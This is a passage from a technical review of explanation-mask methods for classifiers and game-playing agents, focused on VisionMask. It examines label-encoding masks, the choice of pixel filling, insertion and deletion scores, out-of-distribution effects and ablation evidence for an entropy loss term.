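Here Zᵢ is 1 if the selector picks word i and 0 otherwise. The compactness condition limits the number of selected words and how often the selection starts or stops. The complement must reveal at least h less about the label than the selection does. For example, if two labels are equally common and the selected words determine the correct one, the complement can contain no information about the label when h = 1 bit, and up to half a bit when h = 0.5.

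Comprehensiveness is meant to prevent what Yu and colleagues call *degeneration*. A selector that can infer the label from the full text could select the first word whenever the label is 0 and the last word whenever it is 1. The predictor then learns to use the word's position and ignore its meaning. The selection is sufficient and as short as possible, but it explains nothing. It fails the comprehensiveness condition because almost all the real evidence is still in the complement, so H(Y | Rᶜ) is close to zero.

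To enforce that condition, they add a third network, the *complement predictor*, which learns to guess the label from the unselected words. The selector minimizes

L_p + λ_g max(0, L_p − L_u + h) + penalties for length and for scattered words

where L_p is the predictor's loss and L_u the complement predictor's loss. The selector therefore helps the predictor and works against the complement predictor, which keeps adapting to whatever evidence the selector leaves behind. (The published formulas put a minus sign in front of both losses, but the argument only works without it.)

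They prove that a selection meeting all three conditions is a global optimum of this loss. The proof matches each part of the loss to one condition and assumes that both predictors are powerful enough to reach their lowest possible losses. It doesn't show that training will find such a selection, or that one exists for a given task. For example, if a long review repeats its verdict in every sentence, no short selection can be comprehensive.

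In the experiments, the complement predictor helped most when the selector was most able to cheat. One selector received a label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. On beer reviews, only 68% of the words it picked fell within the passages that people had marked as relevant. Adding the complement predictor raised this to 86%, while label accuracy fell only from 87.1% to 86.2%.

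The unselected words were still predictive. On a set of shorter reviews, a predictor trained on them reached 73.6% accuracy with the third network and 85.8% without it, when chance was about 50%. In a task of finding related questions on a help forum, the unselected words were about as useful as the selected ones, with scores of 48.4 and 48.6 out of 100. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to each question containing many informative words.

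### Masks that encode the answer

Image masks can carry a code in the same way. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, trained a mask network and a classifier together, penalizing the amount of information the masked image retained. In one experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 4 and four solid rectangles. The masks often selected rectangles and none of the digit, yet the classifier was about 99% accurate because it had learned which pattern of visible rectangles stood for which digit.

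They exposed the code by also revealing a randomly placed patch of each image. Extra pixels shouldn't make the digit harder to recognize if a mask shows real evidence, but they can easily garble a code. Accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. When they revealed random patches throughout training, the masks moved to the digits themselves, and accuracy on the randomized masks stayed above 93% for every digit.

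A mask can encode the answer without marker rectangles. In another experiment, the task was to count the digits in photographs of house numbers. Under a tight limit on information, the masks hid most of a four-digit image and almost none of a one-digit image. The size of the mask alone predicted the count with 59% accuracy, only three points below the accuracy of the classifier that saw the masked image.

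Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution for such jointly trained systems selects at most one feature per input. In their experiments, a published method called L2X selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. They gave the same pixels to another network, EVAL-X, which had trained on randomly masked images and so had no chance to learn the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

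A test on the complement catches all of these examples in principle, because the masks leave the digits or the meaningful words almost untouched. But training a new predictor on the *selected* region would be a mistake because, as Jethani and colleagues point out, it could learn the code again. The selected region needs a predictor that hasn't trained on the masks, such as EVAL-X or the fixed agent.

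VisionMask is less exposed to this problem than the jointly trained systems because its agent's weights stay fixed, so the agent can't learn a new code from the explainer. The explainer could still exploit quirks the agent already has, like the one that led a classifier to label a masked picture of a bird as a frog.

### Codes that a complement test misses

A mask can also encode part of the answer while leaving no evidence about the decision in the unselected region. Suppose a junction has two traffic lights and a lane marking that shows which of them applies. Each light is red half the time, independently of the other, and the marking points to each light half the time. An agent stops with probability 0.9 if the light that applies is red and 0.1 if it is green. The mask selects only the light that applies.

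The complement contains the other light and the lane marking. Neither shows whether the hidden light is red, so a new predictor can't exceed 50% accuracy. The mask therefore passes perfectly, even though it omits the marking, which the agent needs to know which light to obey. If the agent's output on a partly hidden frame is its average over matching states, the mask also passes the uniform and base-rate tests, since both targets are 0.5 here.

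Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove this result for three coin flips arranged in the same way. They define encoding by comparing two predictions. One uses only the selected values, and the other also uses the fact that the mask selected that region. A mask encodes if, for some selections that really occur,

p(y | x_v = a, the mask selects v) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

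where v is the selected region and a its contents. At the junction, someone who sees that the left light is red, but doesn't know why the mask selected it, should expect the agent to stop with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Someone who knows that the mask always selects the light that applies should expect 0.9. The extra 0.2 comes from the lane marking, which the mask has used but not shown.

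A strict sufficiency test can catch this. An agent that averages over matching states would stop with probability 0.7 when it sees only the red light, compared with 0.9 on the full frame. A test with a tolerance of 0.1 would reject the mask, but a test that checks only whether the top action stays the same, like VisionMask's accuracy score, would accept it.

Puli and colleagues also tested several masks on images made of four patches. The colour of the left-hand patches determined whether the label, cat or dog, came from the animal at the top right or the one at the bottom right. The table gives the loss of a new predictor trained on what each mask left behind. A loss of 0.69, the highest possible, means the predictor was only guessing.

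| What the mask selects | Does it encode? | Loss on the complement |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that decides the label | No | 0.69 |
| Always the bottom right patch | No | 0.59 |
| A position that depends on the predicted label | Yes | 0.51 |
| The patch whose contents best fit the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 |
| Only the animal that decides the label | Yes | 0.69 |

The complement test detects the position code but gives the other two encoding masks a perfect score. It also ranks those two above the mask that always selects the same patch, which is incomplete but doesn't conceal how it was chosen.

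Their alternative score, STRIPE-X, measures how well the selected values predict the label and subtracts a penalty for any information added by the choice of region. With a large enough penalty, it ranks every mask that doesn't encode above every mask that does. It separated the two groups correctly in the image experiment. However, it uses additional trained networks to estimate both terms, and errors in those estimates can change the ranking.

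Explanations from the language model Llama 3 had the same omission. Puli and colleagues gave it reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, and some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two. They asked it to judge the film and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the correct adjective but left out the closing sentence, which was needed to tell which adjective described the film.

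*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives a condition that rules out such codes. A selection leaks no information about the label or the hidden features if and only if its probability depends solely on the values it reveals. Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by revealing features in steps and choosing each one using only those already revealed. At the junction, SUWR would have to reveal the lane marking before using it to choose a light, so the marking would appear in the explanation. VisionMask's explainer has no such guarantee, because it takes in the whole frame before producing a mask.

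### Correct masks that fail

This requirement can also rule out a good mask, because a new predictor may recover the decision from the hole the mask leaves. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A correct mask selects the object, but removing the object leaves a blank area on the same side, and a new predictor can infer the answer from the position of that area.

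This effect can be large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a network only on the masks from common saliency methods, without any of the image content. For one method, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The toy driving agent has the same problem if the blanks are recognizable. Suppose a mask selects the car and the sign in obstacle states and nothing on a clear road. A new predictor would learn to predict braking from the blanks, even though no trace of the obstacle remains. Selecting both patches in every state would avoid this, since the blanks would then always be in the same place.

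Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by filling the blanks from neighbouring pixels, which makes the blanks harder to detect. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the corrected test was still sensitive to generic processing of the heat maps. Another option is to train the new predictor on randomly masked frames, as Jethani and colleagues do for EVAL-X. The positions of the blanks are then unrelated to the action during training, so the predictor can't learn to use them.

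### Masks for any possible classifier

Żołna and colleagues make availability the goal of the mask itself. Instead of explaining one classifier, they look for the mask m with the best average score over all possible classifiers f:

maximize E_f[ S(m, f) ], with weights p(f | D, m) ∝ p(f) exp(−L(m, f))

S is their entropy score for a single classifier, including the penalty on mask size. D is the training data, and L is the classifier's loss on images with the selected region hidden. A classifier that still does well on those images gets a large weight, so the mask's overall score depends most on the classifiers that are best at finding the remaining evidence.

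Their example is two identical pictures side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another uses only the right. The two classifiers get equal weights when nothing is hidden, so the best mask has to cover both copies.

Nobody can compute an average over all possible networks, so the method approximates it by alternately training the classifier and the mask network. After each small change to the classifier, the method may store a copy. It then improves the mask against the current classifier with 50% probability, and otherwise against an older copy. The older copies matter because a classifier that has just switched to new evidence might no longer respond to the old evidence if the mask uncovered it. But in the localization tests, using only the latest classifier worked almost as well.

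A mask of this kind suits some purposes well. Żołna and colleagues mention medical images, where a doctor may want to see every area that could affect a diagnosis, including areas that a particular network overlooks.

### Whether such a mask still explains the agent

One objection is that a mask for any possible predictor no longer explains this one. Żołna and colleagues write that their finished mask network "only depends on an input image". If an image contains two identical copies side by side, an agent that uses the left copy and an agent that uses the right copy would get the same mask, so the mask can't show how they differ. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, make a similar objection to tests that retrain a model, because the retrained model isn't the one being explained.

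This view could mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the agent would still brake if the camera missed the car. For the agent that ignores signs, testing with a newly trained predictor would require the mask to include the sign. The engineer might then conclude that the agent would brake for the sign alone, when it would drive on.

The requirement can also make masks very large. If obstacles are slightly more common near school gates, the gate helps a new predictor a little even when the agent never responds to scenery. To pass a strict test, the mask would have to include the gate and anything else in the frame that correlates with obstacles. Yu and colleagues avoid this by using a gap h, which allows some information in the complement, but someone has to decide how much.

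Puli and colleagues offer a partial answer by separating explanations of data from explanations of a model. To explain a model, the new predictor should be trained to predict the model's outputs instead of the true labels. For an agent, that means predicting the action it took, even if the action was a mistake. This ties the mask to the agent's behaviour, but not to how the agent produces that behaviour. Two agents that act identically in every state they meet would get the same mask, even if one responds to cars and the other to signs.

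However, relying only on the fixed model is also risky, because a model can behave differently when part of its input is missing. Hsia and colleagues showed this with a film review classifier. They measured how far its confidence dropped when they removed the words that an explanation had highlighted, then added a second network that recognized such incomplete reviews and changed the output. For one explanation method, the average drop increased from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's predictions on complete reviews did not change. With the second network, even removing randomly chosen words produced an average drop of 0.65, more than any of the real explanation methods had produced without it.

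An agent with a similar addition could return a uniform distribution for every partly hidden frame, and any mask would then pass the uniform test. A new predictor trained on the agent's ordinary decisions would be unaffected and could still detect any evidence the mask had left in the unselected region.

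## How the filling for hidden pixels changes the result

Nearly every image test described so far replaces the hidden pixels with something else, and the result depends on the replacement. If empty road covers the car and the sign, the toy driving agent accelerates. If black rectangles cover them instead, it might brake, for instance if dark shapes on the road were usually lorries during its training.

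### What each filling tests

The common fillings answer different questions.

| Filling | Question the test answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Black | What does the agent do if these pixels turn black? | Black may already mean something to the agent |
| Mean colour of the dataset | What does it do if they turn a typical colour? | Real frames rarely contain such flat patches |
| Blur | Does it need the fine detail here? | Large shapes and colours remain visible |
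| Plain background | What would it do if the objects here were absent? | An object's absence can itself be evidence |
| Generated content | What would it do if something else plausible were here? | The generator may put the evidence back |
| Average over real data | What would it do on average, across everything that could be here? | It takes many runs, and data that fit the visible part |

A plain background suits the view that the agent only has to change its decision, since the aim is to find out what the agent would have done on a clear road. Averaging suits the view that the complement should give the base rate. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* builds averaging into its definitions, although they allow any reference distribution, including a single fixed image. Under the uniform view, the filling should leave the agent with no preference among actions,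 but none of the fillings in the table is designed to do that.

For VisionMask, Zuo and colleagues fill the hidden pixels with a plain background chosen for each game. They use a constant blue for *Ms. Pac-Man* and the default grey for *Highway-env*. For *Super Mario Bros.* and *Enduro*, they take the background colour from each state. For *Seaquest*, they use one picture that combines an empty sea with the background of the oxygen bar. This picture works well for sharks, because a hidden shark becomes open water, but a hidden oxygen bar presumably looks like an empty one.

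### The blank-input problem

When a mask selects every pixel, the formula for the complement input becomes

s_c = s ⊙ 0 + r ⊙ 1 = r

The original frame has dropped out completely, and the agent's output is π(r), its action distribution for a frame made only of filling. If all K masks select everything, VisionMask's uniform-output term is

L_ne = −H(π(r)) / K

The term's lowest value is −(log K)/K, and a mask of all ones reaches it only if π(r) is uniform. Zuo and colleagues describe selecting all the pixels as an easy way to minimize the term, and they add the area penalty to prevent it. Their description is right only for a filling that gives a uniform action distribution.

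The toy agent favors some actions over others on an empty road, so no choice of whole patches could raise the entropy of its output above 1.36 bits, which is 0.64 bits below that of a uniform distribution.

Training can still narrow this gap by leaving a half-faded car in the complement, as in the earlier example. Even a very faint trace helps. If it moves a small amount of probability δ from accelerate to brake, the entropy rises by about δ × log₂(0.7/0.1) ≈ 2.8δ bits. With a real network, the trace that narrows the gap most may not look like a car. Phang and colleagues warn that a mask network trained against a fixed classifier can learn adversarial edits, which change the output as desired without marking anything meaningful. A penalty on jagged masks makes such edits harder to learn, but VisionMask's default loss doesn't include one.

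*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an image made only of filling should produce almost equal logits for every class. The paper tested a standard ImageNet classifier on eight such images, and the classifier confidently predicted a class for most of them. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for VisionMask's agents, although it would take only one run of the agent per blank frame. *Super Mario Bros.* and *Enduro* would require many blank frames, because the background colour depends on the state. That colour may also give the agent a clue about where it is in the game.

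One solution is to find a better blank image. Picard and colleagues search for one that brings all the activations entering the network's last layer to zero. The images they found looked very different across networks, so each network needs its own. Such an image also doesn't guarantee a uniform output, because when the last layer's inputs are zero, its logits equal its biases. An agent whose biases favour accelerating would still favour accelerating.

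Another solution is to keep the filling but compare the output on the complement with π(r) instead of the uniform distribution. A mask of all ones then passes with any filling, as it should, and the incentive to leave traces disappears. The brain-scan experiment described earlier did this, using the network's output of 0.64 on the mean image as its baseline. But the agent's response to a blank frame may be close to arbitrary, and the comparison would then mean little.

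### Insertion and deletion scores

Two popular scores depend on the filling as well. Both start by ranking the pixels from the highest mask value to the lowest.

- For the *deletion score*, the tester replaces the top-ranked pixels with the filling, a few at a time, and records the probability of the agent's original action after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, or roughly the average probability. Lower is better, because hiding important pixels should quickly make the action less likely.
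- For the *insertion score*, the tester starts from a frame made only of filling and restores the top-ranked pixels first. Higher is better.

Researchers still rely on both, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) even trains an explainer to optimize them directly.

The deletion curve ends at the blank frame and the insertion curve begins there, so the probability of the original action in π(r) affects both scores. Suppose a mask ranks the toy agent's patches in the order car, sign, scenery. With empty road as the filling, the probability of braking during deletion is 0.91, 0.91, 0.10 and 0.10, averaging 0.51. During insertion it is 0.10 and then 0.91 three times, averaging 0.71. Now suppose that with a black filling, the agent brakes with probability 0.4 when it sees neither obstacle. For the same mask and agent, the deletion score rises to 0.66, which is worse, and the insertion score rises to 0.78,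 which is better.

The filling can also change which mask is best. Picard and colleagues show this for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Take a feature with value 10 and weight 1, and another with value 1 and weight 3. Setting the first to zero lowers the output by 10 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so the first looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 0.5 on average for the first feature and 1.5 for the second, so now the second looks more important. (Their proposition about noise says that removing the features with the highest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. It should be the lowest weights, since this noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive. The best order still depends on the weights alone, as they say.)

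The paper's main experiment scored more than 15 explanation methods on an ImageNet classifier with 11 fillings. The deletion ranking of the methods changed a great deal with the filling, so a researcher could pick a filling that favours a particular method.

### VisionMask's comparison of four fillings

Zuo and colleagues compared four fillings on *Super Mario Bros.* The figures are percentages. "Same action" is VisionMask's accuracy score, and sparseness is higher when a few pixels hold most of the mask's total value.

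| Filling | Same action | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8 | 67.5 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| Black | 95.9 | 51.7 | 16.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 97.6 | 54.5 | 18.2 | 45.5 |
| Blur | 94.4 | 56.9 | 25.0 | 56.6 |

No filling scores best on both insertion and deletion. Background has the best insertion score by more than ten points, but black and mean both score better on deletion. Black has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Zuo and colleagues chose background because its results were the most balanced, which is reasonable if one has to choose.

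It's much less clear that background produces better *masks*. The published procedure for both scores uses the same symbol r for the filling as the training procedure does, and the paper doesn't mention a common filling for the tests. If each set of masks was tested with its own filling, the four rows come from four different tests. The results fit this explanation, since both scores rise from black to mean to background, as they did for the toy agent when the blank frame made the original action more likely. Mario usually has to move right, and an agent that sees only sky might well do so anyway. Testing all four sets of masks with all four fillings would settle the question.

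The sparseness column is more informative here because sparseness depends only on the mask values, not on the test filling. It ranges from 28.5 to 62.3, so the choice of filling during training changed the masks. Some of the difference might disappear with other settings, since each filling may need its own loss weights. For a similar reason, Huber and colleagues tuned the parameters of several saliency methods for Atari agents before comparing them.

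### Inputs unlike anything in training

A half-blanked frame is usually an *off-distribution input*, meaning it is unlike anything the network saw in training. The output may therefore change because the image is strange, not because evidence is missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Its classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet images, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant colour. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the evidence was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

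A necessity test on the original classifier would have been badly misleading. A random mask covering 90% of the image would have seemed to contain almost everything that mattered, even though a suitably trained network did nearly as well as before using only the remaining 10%.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that there is a problem but describe it differently. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the change in output, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has *learned*. In their example, a model learns whether single words are positive or negative. To explain its output, a tester replaces the word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. The model can't have learned how to treat the placeholder,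 so its output there depends mostly on things like its random initial weights.

Their version is more useful for explanation masks because it applies directly to a fixed agent. Two copies of the toy agent with different starting weights could drive identically on every real road but respond differently to an all-black frame. The same mask might then pass the uniform test for one copy and fail it for the other.

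Insertion scores depend especially on unfamiliar images, because the test starts from a blank frame. Picard and colleagues measured how far each image was from the training data, as represented inside the network. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from that data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. Insertion rankings were fairly stable across fillings, but they think this is because any method scores well if it quickly makes the image resemble the training data again. This could also have contributed to VisionMask's high insertion score with background filling, since a Mario frame with a few objects against a plain sky is probably closer to the agent's training data than a mostly black one.

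They also found a trade-off among the existing fillings. Those that removed more information, measured by how much the logits shrank, moved the image further from the training data. Their own optimized image did better than the others on the two measures together.

### Retraining on masked inputs

Hooker and colleagues address this problem by training a new classifier on masked images and measuring how much accuracy it loses. The new classifier has seen the filling during training, but the method requires a lot of computation. To compare 18 sets of importance estimates on three collections of photographs, they made 540 altered datasets, half for training and half for testing. They trained five networks on each training set, about 1,350 in all. Because these are not the original network, *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more an indicator of the key features in the dataset than a measurement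 of the particular model.

The shape of the hidden region affects this test too. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, hiding a random half of the pixels in bird photographs left a retrained classifier with 71% accuracy, while hiding a single random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%, even though neither mask contained any information about a model. Blurring the heat maps, which makes the hidden regions more compact, improved their scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the classifier.

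Hase and colleagues train the model on masked inputs, so that the tester can still explain an individual decision. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of the words hidden. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. On partly hidden text it rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement for the hidden words made almost no difference after this training.

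The explanations then often scored worse. On one dataset, ordinary models lost no confidence when they saw only the words a random search had selected, while the retrained models lost about 15 points. Hase and colleagues explain that words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar. Masks may get some of their good scores with ordinary agents for the same reason.

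For an agent, the labels could be its own recorded actions. The agent would then minimize its average loss on a completely blank frame by predicting its base rates, meaning how often it takes each action. This remedy would make a uniform output on the complement harder to reach for any agent that takes some actions more often than others. It also changes the agent, so anyone explaining an agent already in use would have to show that the retrained version makes its decisions in the same way.

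### Correcting the output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the original network alone. They show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas, with the tumour still in view. Their method, MCal, applies a simple correction to the logits z:

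R(z) = Wz + b

MCal fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected output on a masked input predicts the top class that the network gave to the full input. For an agent with seven actions, this requires learning only 56 numbers, and the training problem has no false optima. The size of the error depends on how much of the input is hidden, so the paper recommends a separate correction for each level of masking. MCal often matched or beat retraining, though retraining was best on the brain scans. Building support for missing features into the model was less reliable, and for one type of model it made the bias worse on two datasets.

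MCal takes little compute, but it builds in a target distribution over actions. A blank frame always gives the same logits, so the best the correction can do is return the share of states in which each action is the top one. For the toy agent, these shares are 0.8 for accelerate and 0.2 for brake. Their entropy is 0.72 bits, even further from uniform than the uncorrected output.

Their measure of bias has a related weakness. It compares how often the model picks each class on masked and on full inputs, and counts any shift as bias. An ideal agent that returned its base rate on every blank frame would always pick accelerate, its most common action, so the measure would wrongly count it as biased.

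### Generated content

Filling the hidden region with realistic content avoids retraining, but it requires a good generator, and what the generator tends to draw affects the test result. In the experiment with smiling faces, for example, the generator redrew the hidden smile.

Picard and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. When a tester hides the snow, the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. When the tester hides the dog, the generator replaces it with snow too, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses. They also show two very different masks, one made of random pixels, for which the generator restored nearly the same picture, so both masks would get the same deletion score.

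The measured benefits of infilling are small so far. Phang and colleagues tested their mask networks with two infilling generators and with blur. With a fixed classifier, the localization error was 36.1% without infilling, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with the generators. One generator improved a different score, which rewards small regions that the classifier can still recognize.

Averaging over many generated fillings doesn't necessarily help either. When Hase and colleagues hid random words from ordinary text classifiers, accuracy was often more than ten points lower when they averaged over plausible replacements than when they used the best simple placeholder. They take lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are less familiar, but a plausible new word can also change the meaning of a sentence, so a different answer may be correct.

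## What experiments show about the uniform-output term

Testing whether the uniform-output term improves VisionMask's masks would require training the explainer with and without it while keeping everything else the same. Zuo and colleagues come close to this once, in a small test on *Super Mario Bros.* Their main experiments compare VisionMask as a whole with other methods.

### VisionMask against five other methods

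These comparisons covered six environments: *Super Mario Bros.*, *Enduro*, *Seaquest*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *VizDoom* and *Highway-env*. Of the five rival methods, the one by Greydanus and colleagues and a refinement of it called SARFA were made for agents. The other three, LIME, RISE and the Explainer, came from work on image classifiers. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input, and RISE averages many random masks, weighted by their effect on the output.

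Besides accuracy, insertion and deletion, the experiments also measured sparseness and how much a mask changes when the frame changes slightly. VisionMask had the best accuracy and insertion scores in every environment, and the best deletion score in all but *Super Mario Bros.*, where RISE did better (18.9 against VisionMask's 20.4).

The Explainer is the most similar rival. In the table, each cell gives the Explainer's score and then VisionMask's, in percent.

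| Environment | Same action | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros.* | 92.2 / 95.9 | 49.0 / 67.6 | 23.6 / 20.4 |
| *Enduro* | 90.2 / 98.7 | 33.1 / 41.2 | 34.2 / 32.9 |
| *Seaquest* | 95.3 / 99.6 | 30.0 / 34.3 | 13.4 / 6.4 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 97.6 / 98.7 | 59.2 / 62.8 | 19.6 / 17.0 |
| *VizDoom* | 84.2 / 87.8 | 17.6 / 18.1 | 14.4 / 14.2 |
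| *Highway-env* | 95.0 / 98.1 | 24.4 / 25.8 | 20.4 / 19.8 |

VisionMask does better in every comparison, though some margins are tiny. But the Explainer also has an entropy term, so these gains can't show what such a term contributes. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains to the loss terms that contrast one action with another.

The filling may also explain part of the largest gain, 18.6 points on insertion in *Super Mario Bros.* Zuo and colleagues used the Explainer's published implementation, and the Explainer blacks out hidden pixels. With a black filling, VisionMask scored 51.7, close to the Explainer's 49.0.

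In a user study, 63 people saw nine examples of VisionMask's masks, and over 89% found them helpful. This doesn't test the entropy term either, because nobody saw masks from a version trained without it. Participants judged whether a mask was reasonable and matched their own understanding, and a mask can meet both criteria even if the agent relied on something else.

### Adding the losses one at a time

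The test that comes closest to isolating the term starts from the two contrast losses and adds the others in turn, on *Super Mario Bros.*

| Losses used in training | Same action | Insertion | Deletion | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast only | 96.7 | 56.7 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| Contrast, entropy | 96.5 | 56.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Contrast, entropy, area | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| Contrast, entropy, area, smoothness | 95.6 | 64.6 | 20.7 | 60.5 |

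Adding the entropy term made all four scores slightly worse. The changes are too small to mean anything, since 0.2 points of accuracy is about two of the 969 test states. The scores improved only with the area loss. Zuo and colleagues write that entropy and area regularization improve insertion and deletion, which is true of the two together but not of entropy alone.

Limits on mask size matter a lot in other methods too. *EXP-CAM* (2025) finds masks that preserve an image classifier's internal activations, and reports that these masks grow to cover nearly the whole image if preservation is the only term in the loss.

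The entropy term may still be useful. Without an area loss, the explainer can put most of the frame into the mask, leaving little evidence in the complement for the term to remove. The term should matter most when an area loss is shrinking the mask, but the table has no run that uses the area loss without the entropy term.

The toy driving agent shows what that run could reveal. Suppose that the car and the warning sign each cover a tenth of the frame, and that the target size is also a tenth. In an obstacle state, a brake mask that selects only the car has no area penalty. Adding the sign has two effects on the loss:

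- The area loss rises by 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, multiplied by λ_area.
- The entropy of the output on the complement rises from 0.40 to 0.94 in natural logarithms, so L_ne falls by 0.54 / 16 ≈ 0.034, multiplied by λ_ne.

The contrast losses stay the same, because the agent brakes with probability 0.91 either way. The full loss therefore favours including the sign only if λ_ne is more than about three-quarters of λ_area, and the loss without the entropy term never favours including it. The VisionMask paper doesn't state either weight, so even a completed table wouldn't show whether a larger λ_ne would have had a larger effect.

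In this example, only the deletion score depends on whether the mask selects the sign as well as the car. Restoring the car first gives an insertion score of 0.71 in both cases. The deletion score is 0.51 if the mask selects both patches. If it selects only the car, the sign and the scenery tie for second place, and the deletion score averages 0.61 over the two possible orders. So the near-identical deletion scores in the first two rows of the ablation, 23.7 and 23.8, are more informative than the insertion scores.

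The missing run would have taken little time. Zuo and colleagues report that ten passes through the training data took 0.68 hours, or about 41 minutes.

Even the effect of the area loss is less certain than it looks. It seems to add 11.1 points to the insertion score, but the score for the default settings varies by nearly that much within the paper. It is 57.0 in a separate test of different target sizes, where the default size is 0.1, and about 67.6 elsewhere. Zuo and colleagues do not explain the gap. Perhaps the size test used one of the two other explainer networks they tried, which had similar scores of 56.5 and 56.8. They also do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

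### Whether the outputs became uniform

Measuring the entropy of the agent's output on the unselected region after training would be a more direct check, but Zuo and colleagues don't report that entropy for any environment.

The deletion scores give only a rough indication of whether the output becomes uniform. The *Enduro* agent has nine actions, so a uniform output would give each 11.1%. VisionMask's deletion score there is 32.9%, about three times as high. But that score averages over the whole removal process, including the early steps when most of the evidence is still visible. It also measures only the original action's probability, which could fall to 11% while another action's rises to 80%.

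The training procedure already computes the agent's output on every complement, so the numbers needed for a proper check exist. A useful check would compare the average entropy on the complement of the chosen action's mask with the entropies for the full frame, a frame made only of filling, and the complements of random masks of the same size. If the random masks gave equally high entropy, we could infer little from high entropy about the evidence VisionMask had found.

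### Entropy against lowering one class

The 2020 study of image classifiers by Phang and colleagues is still the closest direct comparison of complement objectives. Unlike the VisionMask ablation, it includes a run with a sufficiency objective and a size penalty but no complement objective. The table gives their results for a fixed classifier.

| Objective | Localization error (%) | Saliency metric (lower is better) | Average mask value |
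|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 39.8 | 0.14 | 0.112 |
| Raise entropy on the complement only | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.578 |
| Lower the correct class on the complement only | 41.2 | 0.09 | 0.336 |
| Sufficiency and raise entropy | 35.7 | 0.07 | 0.355 |
| Sufficiency and lower the correct class | 38.0 | 0.08 | 0.116 |

Adding the entropy objective to sufficiency cut the localization error by 4.1 points, compared with 1.8 points for lowering the correct class's score. This difference nearly disappeared when the classifier kept training.

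The *saliency metric* involves the classifier itself. The tester draws a box around the mask, enlarges that part of the image to full size, and computes

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log p

where a is the share of the image inside the box and p is the classifier's probability for the correct class. Small boxes that keep the class recognizable score best. On this measure the two combined objectives are practically tied, so entropy's advantage shows up mainly in the comparison with object boxes.

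The entropy masks may be larger partly because of the tuning. For each objective, Phang and colleagues chose the size and smoothness penalties that gave the lowest localization error, and a larger mask is more likely to fill the box around an object.

The paper says that both complement objectives did "extremely poorly" on their own with a fixed classifier, but their localization errors don't support this. The errors were 39.7% and 41.2%, close to the 39.8% for sufficiency alone. This weakens the case that VisionMask's entropy term couldn't work by itself.

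### Why agreement with object boxes isn't faithfulness

A mask can match an object well without showing what the classifier used. The lowest localization errors in the study came from masks trained against changing classifiers. Phang and colleagues warn that such masks may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. A mask that selects every pixel contains no information about any classifier, yet its localization error was only 50.9%.

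A faithful mask can also match an object badly. Stalder and colleagues found that the masks for "train" included the tracks, probably because most training pictures of trains also show tracks. Their masks for some animals tended to cover just the head. If the classifier used the tracks and the heads, these masks were faithful, but both kinds would score lower when compared with the whole object.

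Their own scores show how far the two standards can differ. On photographs from VOC-2007, hand-drawn outlines of the objects scored −0.98 on a version of the saliency metric, and the Explainer's masks scored a better −1.32. On COCO-2014, the Explainer's masks agreed with the outlines on 65.3% of pixels, while an empty mask agreed on 70.4% because most pixels in those pictures are background.

### The Explainer's masks for each class

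One test by Stalder and colleagues comes fairly close to comparing the Explainer's entropy term with another objective, though they didn't train the Explainer without that term. They couldn't use Dabkowski and Gal's original network on images with several labels, so they trained their own explainer network with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, which lowers the probability of the correct class on the complement. They also included Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from a classifier's internal activations and gradients.

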